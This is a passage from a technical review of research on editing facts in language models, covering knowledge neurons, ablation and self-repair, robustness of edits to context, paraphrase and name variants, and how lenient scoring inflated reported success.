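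Errors in attribution could also produce low scores. Suppose a fact has eight wordings and the search returns ten neurons for each. Four are the same every time, and the other six are errors that never repeat. The union has $4 + 8 \times 6 = 52$ neurons, so the score is 4/52, or 0.08. The fact counts as inconsistent even though the same four neurons make up 40% of every list. With two wordings, the score would be 4/16, or 0.25. Agreement among the three attribution methods doesn't rule out such errors, because all three accumulate gradients in much the same way and may produce the same errors.

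### Zeroing the neurons of one wording

Ablation avoids part of this problem because it tests what neurons do instead of comparing lists. Chen and colleagues set the output vectors of the selected neurons to zero and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They did this with the neurons for one wording and with the union of the neurons for all wordings. The results below are for LLaMA3-8B. The last two rows are for a third way of choosing neurons, which the team developed to solve the problem.

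| Neurons zeroed | Facts | Answer lost, same wording | Answer lost, paraphrases | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | Consistent | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| One wording | Inconsistent | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| All wordings | Consistent | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| All wordings | Inconsistent | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Consistency-aware | Consistent | 30% | 33% | 80% | 2% |
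| Consistency-aware | Inconsistent | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

The second row is the best evidence that neurons change roles with wording. Zeroing the neurons found for an inconsistent fact made the model lose the answer to the original wording in 34% of cases, slightly more often than for consistent facts, but the answer to paraphrases in only 4%. The gap was similar in GPT-2 (50% and 9%) and LLaMA2-7B (36% and 11%). If the searches had mostly picked the wrong neurons, zeroing them should have had little effect on any prompt, so it's hard to see how random errors alone could produce this gap. Some of the gap may be overfitting, since a search on one prompt will find neurons that happen to affect that prompt's answer, and the inconsistent facts are by definition those where the searches disagreed.

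Zeroing the union made the model lose the answer to 40% of paraphrases, but it also changed half of the unrelated answers. Much of the effect is therefore presumably general damage from removing so many neurons. The perplexity figure is consistent with this, though it is probably imprecise because it comes from only five random passages at a time.

A change of wording explains why an edit that works on one prompt fails on another, but the table also shows that most edits failed on the original prompt. Even for consistent facts, LLaMA3-8B still gave the right answer in 72% of cases on the prompt used to find the neurons. Replacing the old answer's word vector with a new one, as Dai and colleagues had done, worked in only 30% of cases for consistent facts and 29% for inconsistent ones. So the selected neurons usually contribute to the answer without determining it.

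### Suppressing attention

Chen and colleagues attribute the changes in the neurons to attention, which they say selects the neurons for each query. To test this, they looked for positions that receive a lot of attention. For each head, they added up the attention weights each position receives from the whole prompt and selected every position whose total exceeded 0.3 times the average. They then reduced or increased the attention at those positions and recorded the neurons' activations.

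Reducing the attention lowered the activations of the query's own knowledge neurons considerably, and the probability of the right answer fell. The activations of neurons found for other wordings, and of random neurons, changed little. Increasing the attention raised the knowledge neurons' activations but had much less effect on the answer. The researchers interpret this as saturation, meaning that attention had already selected the right neurons.

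The architecture already implies that the activations will change. The new finding is that the change is concentrated in the relevant neurons, but there is reason to doubt that this reveals a selection mechanism, because the intervention is very broad. Each position distributes a total attention weight of 1, so positions also receive 1 on average, and the threshold works out at 0.3. The first token of the prompt passes this threshold in every head of every layer, because it can attend only to itself. The criterion also doesn't depend on the fact or the answer, so the experiment may disturb most of what the model does with the prompt.

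The choice of neurons may also exaggerate the contrast. An attribution score is proportional to the neuron's activation, so knowledge neurons tend to be strongly active on the prompt that identified them. Almost any disturbance could push them back towards ordinary values, while random neurons start closer to those values. The experiment compared knowledge neurons with random ones under the same suppression of attention. A better test would also suppress attention to other positions with the same total weight and check whether the knowledge neurons stay active.

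### Choosing neurons across several wordings

The third way of choosing neurons in the table gives each neuron a score based on all the paraphrases of a fact:

$$0.7\,\mu - 0.3\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the neuron's scores over the paraphrases and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. With eight paraphrases, a neuron that scores 0.5 on all of them gets 0.35. A neuron that scores 2 on one and 0 on the others gets −0.02, although it had the highest single score. Chen and colleagues edit the neurons whose result is more than 0.3 times the maximum.

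For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, this raised the share of paraphrases that lost their answer from 4% to 30%, and perplexity rose by 9% instead of the 105% from zeroing the union. When the researchers tried to install a new answer, success on paraphrases rose from 8% to 29%. When they edited 100 facts one after another, the method succeeded on 41% of paraphrases, compared with 8% for neurons from one wording, though fewer unrelated answers stayed the same (39% compared with 48%) and results varied a lot between runs.

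These edits are as fixed as the ones they replace, and they don't change attention. They work better because the researchers used more contexts to choose the neurons, as one would expect if the problem is fitting an edit to too few contexts. The results also show that many inconsistent facts have neurons that matter under several wordings. A low consistency score means that these neurons are a small part of the union, as in the example with four stable neurons out of 52.

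The gain may be smaller on new wordings. Chen and colleagues describe no held-out paraphrases, so they may have chosen neurons using the same prompts they later used to test the edits. Using more contexts helped the edits carry over to other wordings but did not raise success on the original wording, which stayed at 34% for erasure and 29% for updates.

### Localised neurons in Llama-2

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) found more support for localisation in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*. They tested Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each, on 552 multiple-choice questions from six school subjects and 600 from six languages. They had the model answer with only the letter of the right option so that the attribution method could handle long answers.

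For each question, they added up a neuron's attribution scores over three prompt templates. They then lowered the scores of neurons that also ranked highly for many other questions, and removed neurons that appeared for more than 30% of questions. This left an average of between 12 and 17 neurons per question. Doubling these neurons' activations changed the probability of the right answer 4.4 times as much for questions from the same subject as for unrelated questions, and setting them to zero changed it 5.6 times as much. For languages, the ratios were 41.2 and 36.0. Many of the subject neurons formed visible clusters in the middle layers.

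An adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method had a ratio of 1.0 for school subjects, meaning its neurons affected unrelated questions just as much as related ones. The filtering therefore matters a great deal. The neurons it removed included ones that promote option letters, punctuation and words such as "and". Such neurons further complicate the consistency score, because they can appear under every wording of a question and make a fact look consistent without having anything to do with it.

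The two studies do not contradict each other. Chen, Dejl and Toni sum over templates before they select any neurons, so they cannot tell whether each template alone would have led to the same ones. They show that a few neurons can matter more for one question than for unrelated questions, which is compatible with those neurons mattering less when the question is reworded. Doubling or zeroing the selected neurons flipped the model's answer, from right to wrong or the reverse, in only 12.6% to 24.8% of cases.

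Many of these neurons have several meanings. Any two school subjects shared 35% to 49% of their neurons, while any two languages shared 2% to 13%. Chen, Dejl and Toni conclude that the model tends to store concepts from several subjects in one neuron (polysemanticity). The overlap might partly reflect what the questions have in common, such as calculations or exam style, so it doesn't directly measure how many meanings a neuron has. But if a biology neuron also serves chemistry, a fixed edit to its output vector will alter both, and which one suffers depends on the input that activates the neuron. This failure of specificity would occur even if the neuron responded identically to every paraphrase.

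### Facts or token patterns

Knowledge neurons may not hold knowledge. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. They took 1,000 sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where BERT has to choose between "those" and "that", and put each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun into all of them. One neuron was among the neurons selected for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". A second neuron showed the same pattern for singular determiners, a little less reliably.

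When the researchers switched off the plural neuron, BERT gave lower probabilities to "these" and "those", and to words that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "two", "both" and "several". So this neuron keeps its role in a wide range of sentences. Yet switching off the number neurons changed BERT's preference between the right and the wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases, so a neuron can have a stable role without being enough to control the output. Grammatical number may be an especially hard case, because a sentence usually signals it in several places.

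Niu and colleagues also noticed that the plural neuron affected "scattered", which is correct with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more common with plural ones. They infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. In their view, MLPs store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge, and the rest of the model determines the final output.

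Two further tests measured whether ROME's edits carry over to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit that changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Over larger sets of facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, the edits succeeded on their own prompts at least 96% of the time, but carried over to synonyms in 52% to 58% of cases and to reversed statements in 24% to 34%.

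A third example seems less convincing. An edit that made the model write "the authors near the taxi drivers is" had no effect on "the pilots near the taxi drivers". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that ROME alters associations between particular words. But ROME is meant to change what the model says about one subject, so leaving "the pilots" unaffected counts as a success for specificity.

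Whether any of this counts as knowledge depends partly on how the word is defined. The practical point for editing is that the neurons have small effects on many outputs and rarely determine one alone. An unedited model can also reproduce a fact in one direction but not the other, so a failure on reversed statements doesn't distinguish an edited association from one learned in training.

### Self-repair

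A component can matter even if ablating it has little effect, because later layers may compensate for its absence. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact.

The study compared two measures of a layer's importance for the model's top answer. The direct effect is how much the layer's output itself adds to the answer's score before the softmax. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond to the change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on its output, making the total effect at least as large.

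The difference came from how later layers responded. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. For middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the loss. So if such a layer adds 2 points to the score, removing it lowers the score by only about 0.6, and an ablation study would underestimate the layer's contribution by a factor of more than three.

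The compensation was also quite regular. For attention layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation. MLPs produced nearly all of the response there, so attention is not the main source of self-repair at every depth. One earlier explanation was that models learn to compensate because dropout switches off random components during training. This model was trained without dropout, so that cannot be the whole explanation.

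*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to single attention heads and to general text. It ablated each head on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its extent varied by head. The paper attributes part of the self-repair to a sparse set of "erasure neurons" in the MLPs, which cancel the output of earlier components. These neurons have no fixed topic because their activity depends on the model's intermediate results. McGrath and colleagues similarly suggest that the late MLPs may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text.

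Self-repair could explain why zeroing a fact's neurons often leaves the answer unchanged. It could also make a neuron's role appear to depend on wording, if later layers compensate for its loss under one wording but not another. But these experiments removed whole layers or heads, a much larger disturbance than zeroing a few neurons, and McGrath and colleagues did not compare paraphrases. A low success rate could equally mean that the attribution method missed most of the neurons involved. Later layers may also react differently to an edit that writes a new answer than to an ablation.

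### What replaces the activation

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed value. Suppose a neuron adds 1 point to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" for each unit of activation. Across ten ordinary texts, its activation is 1 in eight, 3 in one and 9 in one, for an average of 2. On the current prompt its activation is 3, and "Paris" leads by 1.5 points.

| Replacement | New activation | Change in lead | Answer |
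|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | Rome by 1.5 |
| Average | 2 | −1 | Paris by 0.5 |
| Most common value (peak-centred) | 1 | −2 | Rome by 0.5 |
| Value from a random other text (resampled) | 1, 3 or 9 | −2, 0 or +6 | Rome in eight out of ten draws |

Replacing the activation with zero has the largest effect here because it removes even the part that is present in nearly every text. The average is 2, which is not the activation of any text, and it is sensitive to the rare text with an activation of 9. The most common value avoids both problems but ignores how the activation varies. Resampling uses only values that occur. Its average effect is −1, the same as when using the average value, but it changes the answer in most draws.

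Dai et al. and Chen et al. replaced activations with zero. For a neuron that is usually inactive, zero is close to the most common value, so the choice probably matters little. For whole layers, whose typical output is far from zero, it can matter a lot because later layers receive an input unlike any in training. McGrath et al. took replacement activations from 15 other prompts and found that the effect differed considerably between replacements, so using only one would have been unreliable.

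Ablating attention raises the same problem. Lowering the weights at selected positions, as in the experiment on knowledge neurons, may reduce how much a head reads as well as change where it reads from. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, instead gives every position the same weight, so a head at the fifth token reads one fifth from each of the first five. This removes only the weights' dependence on content, since they still sum to one. Making the same replacement in heads that attend to the subject and in randomly chosen heads would be a fairer test of whether attention selects a fact's neurons.

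## Behavioural tests: do edits survive a change of context?

A behavioural test changes the prompt but not the edited model, then checks the answer. It measures what a user would notice, but the same failure can come from a changed edit key, weaker attention to the subject or a competing answer in the text. How much we can learn about attention from a failure therefore depends on what the test changed.

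### Text before the prompt

CounterFact's specificity prompts are a weak test of whether an edit spreads, because they don't mention the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, a prompt about another Paris landmark usually contains no key close to that of "Louvre", so the edit has little effect on it. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) made the test harder in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* by putting the edited statement in front of each prompt, and called the extended dataset CounterFact+. If the edit makes English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt becomes that statement followed by "The native language of Montesquieu is". The answer should still be French. The table gives the percentage of specificity prompts that each model passed.

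| | GPT-2 XL, original prompts | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, original prompts | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

Part of the drop is unrelated to editing. The unedited GPT-J also lost 20 points, probably because the added sentence mentions "English" and language models tend to repeat recent words. Compared with the unedited model, ROME lost 26 more points (46 in total), MEMIT lost 22 more, and fine-tuning with a cap on how far each weight could move lost only 5 more.

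A second measure avoids the problem by giving the edited and unedited models the same prompt and comparing their whole next-word distributions. In GPT-J, the added statement increased the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for fine-tuning. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues use the term "loud facts" for this effect. In one of their examples, mentioning the Louvre made an edited GPT-2 complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Later work on the internals of edited models has traced such failures to attention drift.

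In CounterFact+, an edit fails when the new answer appears where it shouldn't. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests for the opposite failure, in which the old answer returns. For each CounterFact record, the researchers collected entities that Wikidata links to the subject, the old object or the new object, preferring rare, closely related ones. An OpenAI model then wrote an opening sentence of at most 20 words around each entity. If the edit changes Michael Jordan from a basketball player to a soccer player, one opening mentions FIBA, basketball's governing body, and another mentions basketball. The benchmark, CHED, has over 600,000 such openings. An edit succeeds only if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new answer and not the old one.

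When the opening contained the old object, success fell by 38.2% in Llama-3-8B and by 40.4% in Mistral-7B. These are relative drops, averaged over seven methods, including two versions of the team's own. The table gives success rates in Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits. The last column gives the average score on five tests of general ability.

| | No opening | Opening with old object | Opening with word linked to old object | Opening with new object | General ability |
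|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 40.1 | 49.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 93.6 | 47.1 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 78.0 | 90.5 | 95.3 | 7.4 |
| CoRE, varied openings only | 92.7 | 49.8 | 80.1 | 94.8 | 47.6 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 95.1 | 47.6 |

MEMIT's success rate fell by 44.5 points, or 49%, when the old object came first. However, the top row suggests that facts from training are nearly as fragile. When the prompt mentioned the false object, the unedited model gave only the false answer in 40.1% of cases, up from 1.3%. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because an edit also fails if the model mentions both answers, and the unedited model may not have known every fact. But much of what CHED measures is probably a general tendency to copy from the prompt, which affects edited and unedited facts alike.

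The measured success rate also depends on the 50-token window. When Park and colleagues counted only the first 10 tokens, MEMIT's success after a word linked to the old object rose from 72.7% to 86.5%. So in some of the failures, the model gave the new answer first and mentioned the old one later. Success over 10 tokens was lower, at 73.9%, when the same openings came from the user in a chat format.

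Related text lowered edit success more than unrelated text did. With random openings, success over 10 tokens was 92.4%, or 87.4% in the chat format. A related term alone, such as "Magic Johnson", lowered success about as much as a full sentence containing it. These results fit better with an increase in the old answer's lead, which is a change in $\varepsilon$ in the theory section's inequality, than with a change in the edit's strength $s$. If the main problem were that any new text shifts the edit key, random sentences should have lowered success more than they did.

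CoRE, the remedy that came with CHED, changes how MEMIT searches for its value. MEMIT fits the value on openings that start with common words such as "The" or "Because", which have little to do with the fact. CoRE instead uses combinations of the subject, the old object and the new object. It also adds a penalty to the search,

$$\frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\|^2$$

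where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state in layer $\ell$ with opening $i$, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the length of the vectors and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is small when the edited model's internal states are similar whichever opening comes first. Park and colleagues added it because MEMIT's edits had made these states differ more than before.

When the opening contained the old object, CoRE raised success from 46.4% to 55.4% in Llama 3 and from 50.5% to 63.0% in Mistral, with almost no change in general ability. Without an opening, it gained only 1.5 points in Llama 3, so most of the benefit was in robustness. CoRE's edits are as fixed as MEMIT's, which supports the view that fitting to few contexts is part of the problem. It can't be the whole problem, because CoRE still lost 37 points when the old object came first. EMMET, a batch-editing relative of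 ROME, held up much better, but only because its edits overwhelmed the model, reducing general ability from 49.9 to 7.4.

### Other forms of the subject's name

An edit key belongs to one form of a name, but people and places usually have several forms. Yan and colleagues edited single facts in LLaMA-2-7B and then varied the prompt. One test used rephrased names, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". Another shuffled the name's tokens, which turns "Slovenia" into "ia Sloven". A third kept the name and added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. An edit counted as successful only if the model ranked the new answer first.

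| | ROME | ROME with REP |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Rephrased subject | 61.0 | 88.0 |
| Shuffled subject | 13.0 | 59.9 |
| Long unrelated text | 89.8 | 91.7 |
| Rephrased subject, new examples | 62.6 | 75.5 |
| Shuffled subject, new examples | 13.7 | 28.7 |
| Long unrelated text, new examples | 89.8 | 91.3 |

ROME's success rate therefore fell by 39, 87 and 10.2 percentage points. Since it started at 100%, the relative drops are the same. Unrelated text again did limited harm, even when it was several hundred words long.

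Yan and colleagues attribute the failures to keys that are unstable and unspecific. Keys for rephrased and shuffled names generally had a similarity to the edit key below 0.4, where the original key scores 1, and were sometimes no more similar than random keys. To test specificity, they searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for "Michael Jordan" was at the name "Kobe" in a passage about basketball, and the closest for "BMW Z3" was in a passage about a Toyota. They conclude that edits with such keys cannot stay within both of the similarity limits they derived.

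The evidence for this conclusion is incomplete because the two measurements are on different scales. The search results are raw scores in the thousands that increase with the length of a key, so they aren't directly comparable with the normalised similarity of a rephrased name. ROME also left 96.1% of neighbouring facts unchanged in the same experiments, so harmful collisions must be fairly rare among CounterFact's neighbours.

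Their remedy is a separate pathway for edited keys, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP). A small trained module adjusts the key before it reaches the edited matrix:

$$\hat k = k + g(k)\,f(k)$$

The gate $g$ controls whether there is an adjustment at each token, and $f$ determines what the adjustment is. Training moves the keys of other forms of the name towards the edit key, while a second term keeps the edit key in place. The researchers had to normalise the keys' length because the module otherwise learned to increase the similarity by making keys longer.

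REP improved all the robustness scores, while the share of neighbouring facts left unchanged fell by only 1.5 points. But the gains were much smaller on examples outside its training data. For rephrased names, the gain was 12.9 points instead of 27.0. REP is a gated intervention, not a fixed edit, and it doesn't alter the later attention heads. Its success therefore shows that recognising the subject is a large part of the problem.

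It's doubtful that a shuffled name should trigger an edit. Yan and colleagues concede that shuffling doesn't preserve the meaning, and they use the test to show how keys move. Some names refer to someone else when reordered, so an edit to the novelist Henry James should not affect a man called James Henry. An edit that ignores "ia Sloven" could therefore be correctly specific. The case for triggering the edit would be stronger if the unedited model still answered "Europe" after the shuffled name, since the edit would then have failed to reach something the model treats as Slovenia. Without that check, the 87-point drop is poor evidence that edits are unreliable, and the 39-point drop for rephrased names matters more.

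Even the 39 points are only partly an effect of attention. "Republic of Slovenia" ends in the same token as "Slovenia", so the keys differ mainly because attention has added information from different earlier words. But another name for the same subject may end in a different word, and then the residual stream at that token differs even before attention.

### Keys with and without a prefix

Some edits failed much more severely because of a flaw in ROME's original code. The derivation uses one edit key throughout, but the code used the key averaged over prefixed texts in one place and the key without a prefix in another. *The Fall of ROME* (2024) found that this inconsistency caused the cases in which a single edit made the whole model collapse.

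This can happen because ROME divides its update by $(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k_*$. In the two-neuron example, this is 25 when both keys are $(3,4)$ and $C$ is the identity matrix. If the second key is $(4,-2.9)$, the denominator is $12 - 11.6 = 0.4$, and the update is about 60 times as large. Attention contributes by making the two keys differ, but the damage comes from dividing by a number close to zero.

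A corrected version, R-ROME, uses the same kind of key in both places. In tests by Yan and colleagues, it was no more robust than ROME, with 58.9% success on rephrased names and 89.5% with long unrelated text. So the flaw can explain the collapses but not the ordinary failures.

### Doubt and related facts

Users may also question an edited answer, such as by asking whether the model is sure. This question comes after the subject and leaves the subject's edit key unchanged, so a changed key cannot explain a return to the old answer. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) tested edited models as conversational assistants, using attack prompts that imitate practical use, and found their edited knowledge only modestly robust. Popular facts were easier for the model to recall and harder to edit robustly. We would expect this if the old answer has a larger lead for facts that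 occur often in the training text. Researchers have also used prompts that express doubt to test steering, which changes activations while the model runs.

Other tests cover the consequences of an edit. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues (2023), checks whether a model updates related facts that conflict with an edit. MQuAKE, a similar benchmark, uses questions that combine several facts. In one example, the edits make Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state. The model must then name the head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen.

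*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Llama-3-8B found the new answer more likely than the old one on MQuAKE. The rate was 29% without an edit, 34% with MEMIT, 40% with AlphaEdit, 42% with ROME and 72% with fine-tuning on the full statements. Fine-tuning also makes a fixed change to the weights for all inputs, so the poor results of the other methods can't be due to edits being fixed.

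The failure may have simpler explanations that don't require attention to shift. ROME records the key for the second fact at the last token of "United Kingdom", which the question about Santos never mentions. The model has to work out the country internally, possibly at another token and in a later layer than the edited one, so the second edit may never take effect. A model can also store a consequence separately from the fact that implies it. If it has learned separately that the Eiffel Tower is in France, for example, it can answer questions about the country without using the edited fact.

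### Edits made from whole passages

Some newer methods learn from a passage of text instead of one triple at a time. Zhou and colleagues trained models on 975 such passages by ordinary next-token prediction, then asked about each fact separately. They either fine-tuned one MLP module or added small trainable matrices to the MLP layers in one of two ways. Facts that came later in a passage were harder to recall. Between the first and last positions, scores for similarity of meaning fell by up to 38.3% and scores for word overlap by up to 56.0%.

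They call the cause context reliance, meaning that the model ties a fact to the text that preceded it during editing. If a passage gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and then says that he won the 2022 World Cup, the model may need the first fact to recall the second. The researchers checked that the preceding text didn't contain the answer, then put it back in front of the question, and the probability of the right answer almost recovered.

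A theorem about a simplified one-layer transformer shows how a single gradient step can produce this dependence. Suppose almost all attention goes to two tokens, a relevant one $p$ and an incidental one $q$ that receives $\delta$ times as much attention as $p$. The model mixes the two and scales the mixture to length 1. Before the edit, $p$ contributes a score of $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to an old answer. The gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, increases the new answer's score at each token in proportion to that token's share of the mixture. The final scores are approximately as follows.

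| | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ present | $\eta$ | $1/(1+\delta^2)$ |
| Only $p$ present | $\eta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ | $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ |

If both tokens receive equal attention and $\eta$ is 0.8, the new answer scores higher than the old one with the context (0.8 to 0.5) but lower without it (0.57 to 0.71), because the step put half of the new association on a token that is absent from the question.

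Zhou and colleagues conclude that context reliance is inherent in gradient-based optimisation, but their theorem proves less than that because it assumes that $\eta$ is below 1. With $\eta = 1.2$, the same formulas give the new answer 0.85 against 0.71 without the context, so a larger step removes the failure. The researchers acknowledge that real editing takes many steps, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. Attention also plays a modest part in the theorem. It determines the mixture, but the attention weights barely change during the step, and a model that averaged the two tokens would behave the same way.

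Two obvious remedies didn't work. Training on each sentence separately helped slightly with later facts but hurt the early ones, perhaps because words such as "he" no longer had anything to refer to. Training on paraphrases of the whole passage lowered recall at every position. Paraphrasing changes the wording but presumably leaves much the same information before each fact, so recall would still depend on that information. This result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that more varied text makes edits more reliable.

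The team's own method, COIN, also makes a fixed edit, but it is trained to reduce this dependence. Training penalises differences between the model's predictions from the whole preceding passage and its predictions from only the last few tokens. A second penalty discourages changes to the layer's outputs for ordinary text. COIN reduced the decline in word overlap from 41.8% to 22.9%.

A follow-up by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (October 2026), suggests another reason why later facts are hard to recall. Before any editing, the training loss was already lower for later parts of a passage, although all the facts were new to the model. Shuffling the sentences gave the same pattern. The preceding text makes a later fact easier to guess, so training does less to store it. This also weakens the evidence from restoring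 the context, since preceding text can raise the probability of an answer even in an unedited model.

The FOVEATED method makes the preceding text less dependable during editing. Many current models encode position by rotating the attention queries and keys, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. FOVEATED adds a random shift to the positions of the keys in each earlier sentence. A token 10 places back may then appear to be 14 places back at one training step and 7 at the next. After editing, the positions return to normal.

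This could help because the average loss is higher when the right token's lead varies between shifts. Let $m$ be its lead over the other tokens, with loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A steady lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.13. A lead that is 0 under one shift and 4 under another has the same average, but the average loss is 0.36. Training therefore favours predictions that do not depend on where the context seems to be.

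Wu and colleagues added FOVEATED to five editing methods and tested them with two models on three datasets. Word overlap on single-fact questions improved in all 30 combinations, by 4.4 points on average. With LoRA, which adds small matrices, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce its passages perfectly but recovered all the key phrases of an answer for only 43.8% of single-fact questions. FOVEATED raised this to 56.8%. In a smaller test with fine-tuning, removing the shifts but keeping the new training objective eliminated nearly all the gain, so the change to attention during editing mattered. However, the gain was about the same for the fifth and later questions as for the second to fourth. If misleadingly easy training were the main reason for the decline, later facts should have gained more.

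### How scoring inflated success

Results also depend on how researchers score the answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and tried to correct each model's wrong answers by editing it. With LLaMA-2-7B, six methods succeeded on 38.5% of these questions on average, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. The methods differed widely. A corrected version of ROME scored 58.5%, while GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, scored 1.2%.

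The usual scoring was lenient. It gave the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when testing each later one (teacher forcing), cut the output at the length of the right answer, and gave credit for partial matches. Yang and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time, with and without a task instruction before the question. The figures are for ROME in Llama-3-8B, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

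| | Question only | With task instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 96.7 | 85.1 |
| Another model judges the whole answer right or wrong | 95.4 | 78.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 47.8 | 55.6 |

Under the usual scoring, the instruction lowers the score by only 5.5 points. The largest drop, 47.6 points, comes from letting the model generate until it stops on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. In the last row, the instruction raises the score because it makes the model more likely to stop in time. Most of the difference between 96% and 38.5% therefore has little to do with context, and some of it may not be due to editing either, since an unedited model can also keep generating after its answer.

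Context still affects success under stricter scoring. For ROME in Llama-3-8B, rewording the question lowered success from 98.7% to 86.5% under the usual scoring and from 69.1% to 57.0% under the realistic scoring. Rewording lowered success by about 12 points under both, while the change of scoring lowered it by about 30. Meng and colleagues also used a lenient test, which ROME passed on 96.4% of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL. When Yan and colleagues required the new answer to be the first choice in LLaMA-2-7B, ROME passed on 63.8%. The models differ, but the stricter criterion probably accounts for much of the gap.

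Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another, which reduced ROME's success rate to 0.1%. Even the lenient score fell to between 3% and 11%, so the drop probably comes from accumulated damage to the weights rather than sensitivity to the prompt.

### From context to attention

Earlier text can affect a later answer only through attention, in unedited models as well as in edited ones, whether or not the edit succeeds. The case against fixed edits therefore needs evidence that attention weights change with the context in a way that weakens the edit or lets the old answer bypass it.

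Park and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They averaged the last token's attention to each word of the opening over all heads and layers, and found that the linked word received the most attention more often than the 21% expected by chance. After a CoRE edit, the word with the most attention was linked to the old answer less often than before, and to the new answer more often. But a word can receive attention without affecting the answer, and an average over all heads can hide the few that matter. CoRE also changes only MLP weights, so the shift in attention may be a result of the better edit rather than the reason it works.

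Two more measurements would help separate the causes. The first is the edit's strength at the subject, with and without the opening. If it stays near 100% and the old answer still returns, a changed key is not the cause. The second is whether the new answer comes back when the opening is kept but the last position is blocked from attending to the rival word. Doing the same with facts the model learned in training would show how much of the effect is specific to edits.

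## Inside edited models: how attention reads an edit

Behavioural tests show that an edited model gives a wrong answer, but not which part of the model produced it. To find out, researchers have recorded attention weights and layer outputs inside edited models, then restored or removed some of them to see whether the answer changes. They have studied both edits that change answers to unrelated questions and edits after which the old answer returns. These experiments have also led to a stronger claim, that edits work at all only because they capture attention.

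### Attention drift towards the edited subject

In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied edits that spread to other facts, using two tests in which the prompt mentions the edited subject. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York. The relation test asks about another property of the tower, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The distracting-neighbour test, like CounterFact+, states the edited fact before asking about a different subject, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". The model passes if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer.

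The researchers used 1,683 facts and had GPT-4 remove questions whose answers the edit might reasonably change. If an edit makes the chemist Carl Bosch Canadian instead of German, his birthplace could change too, so a fair test of specificity needs a question about something unrelated, such as his gender.

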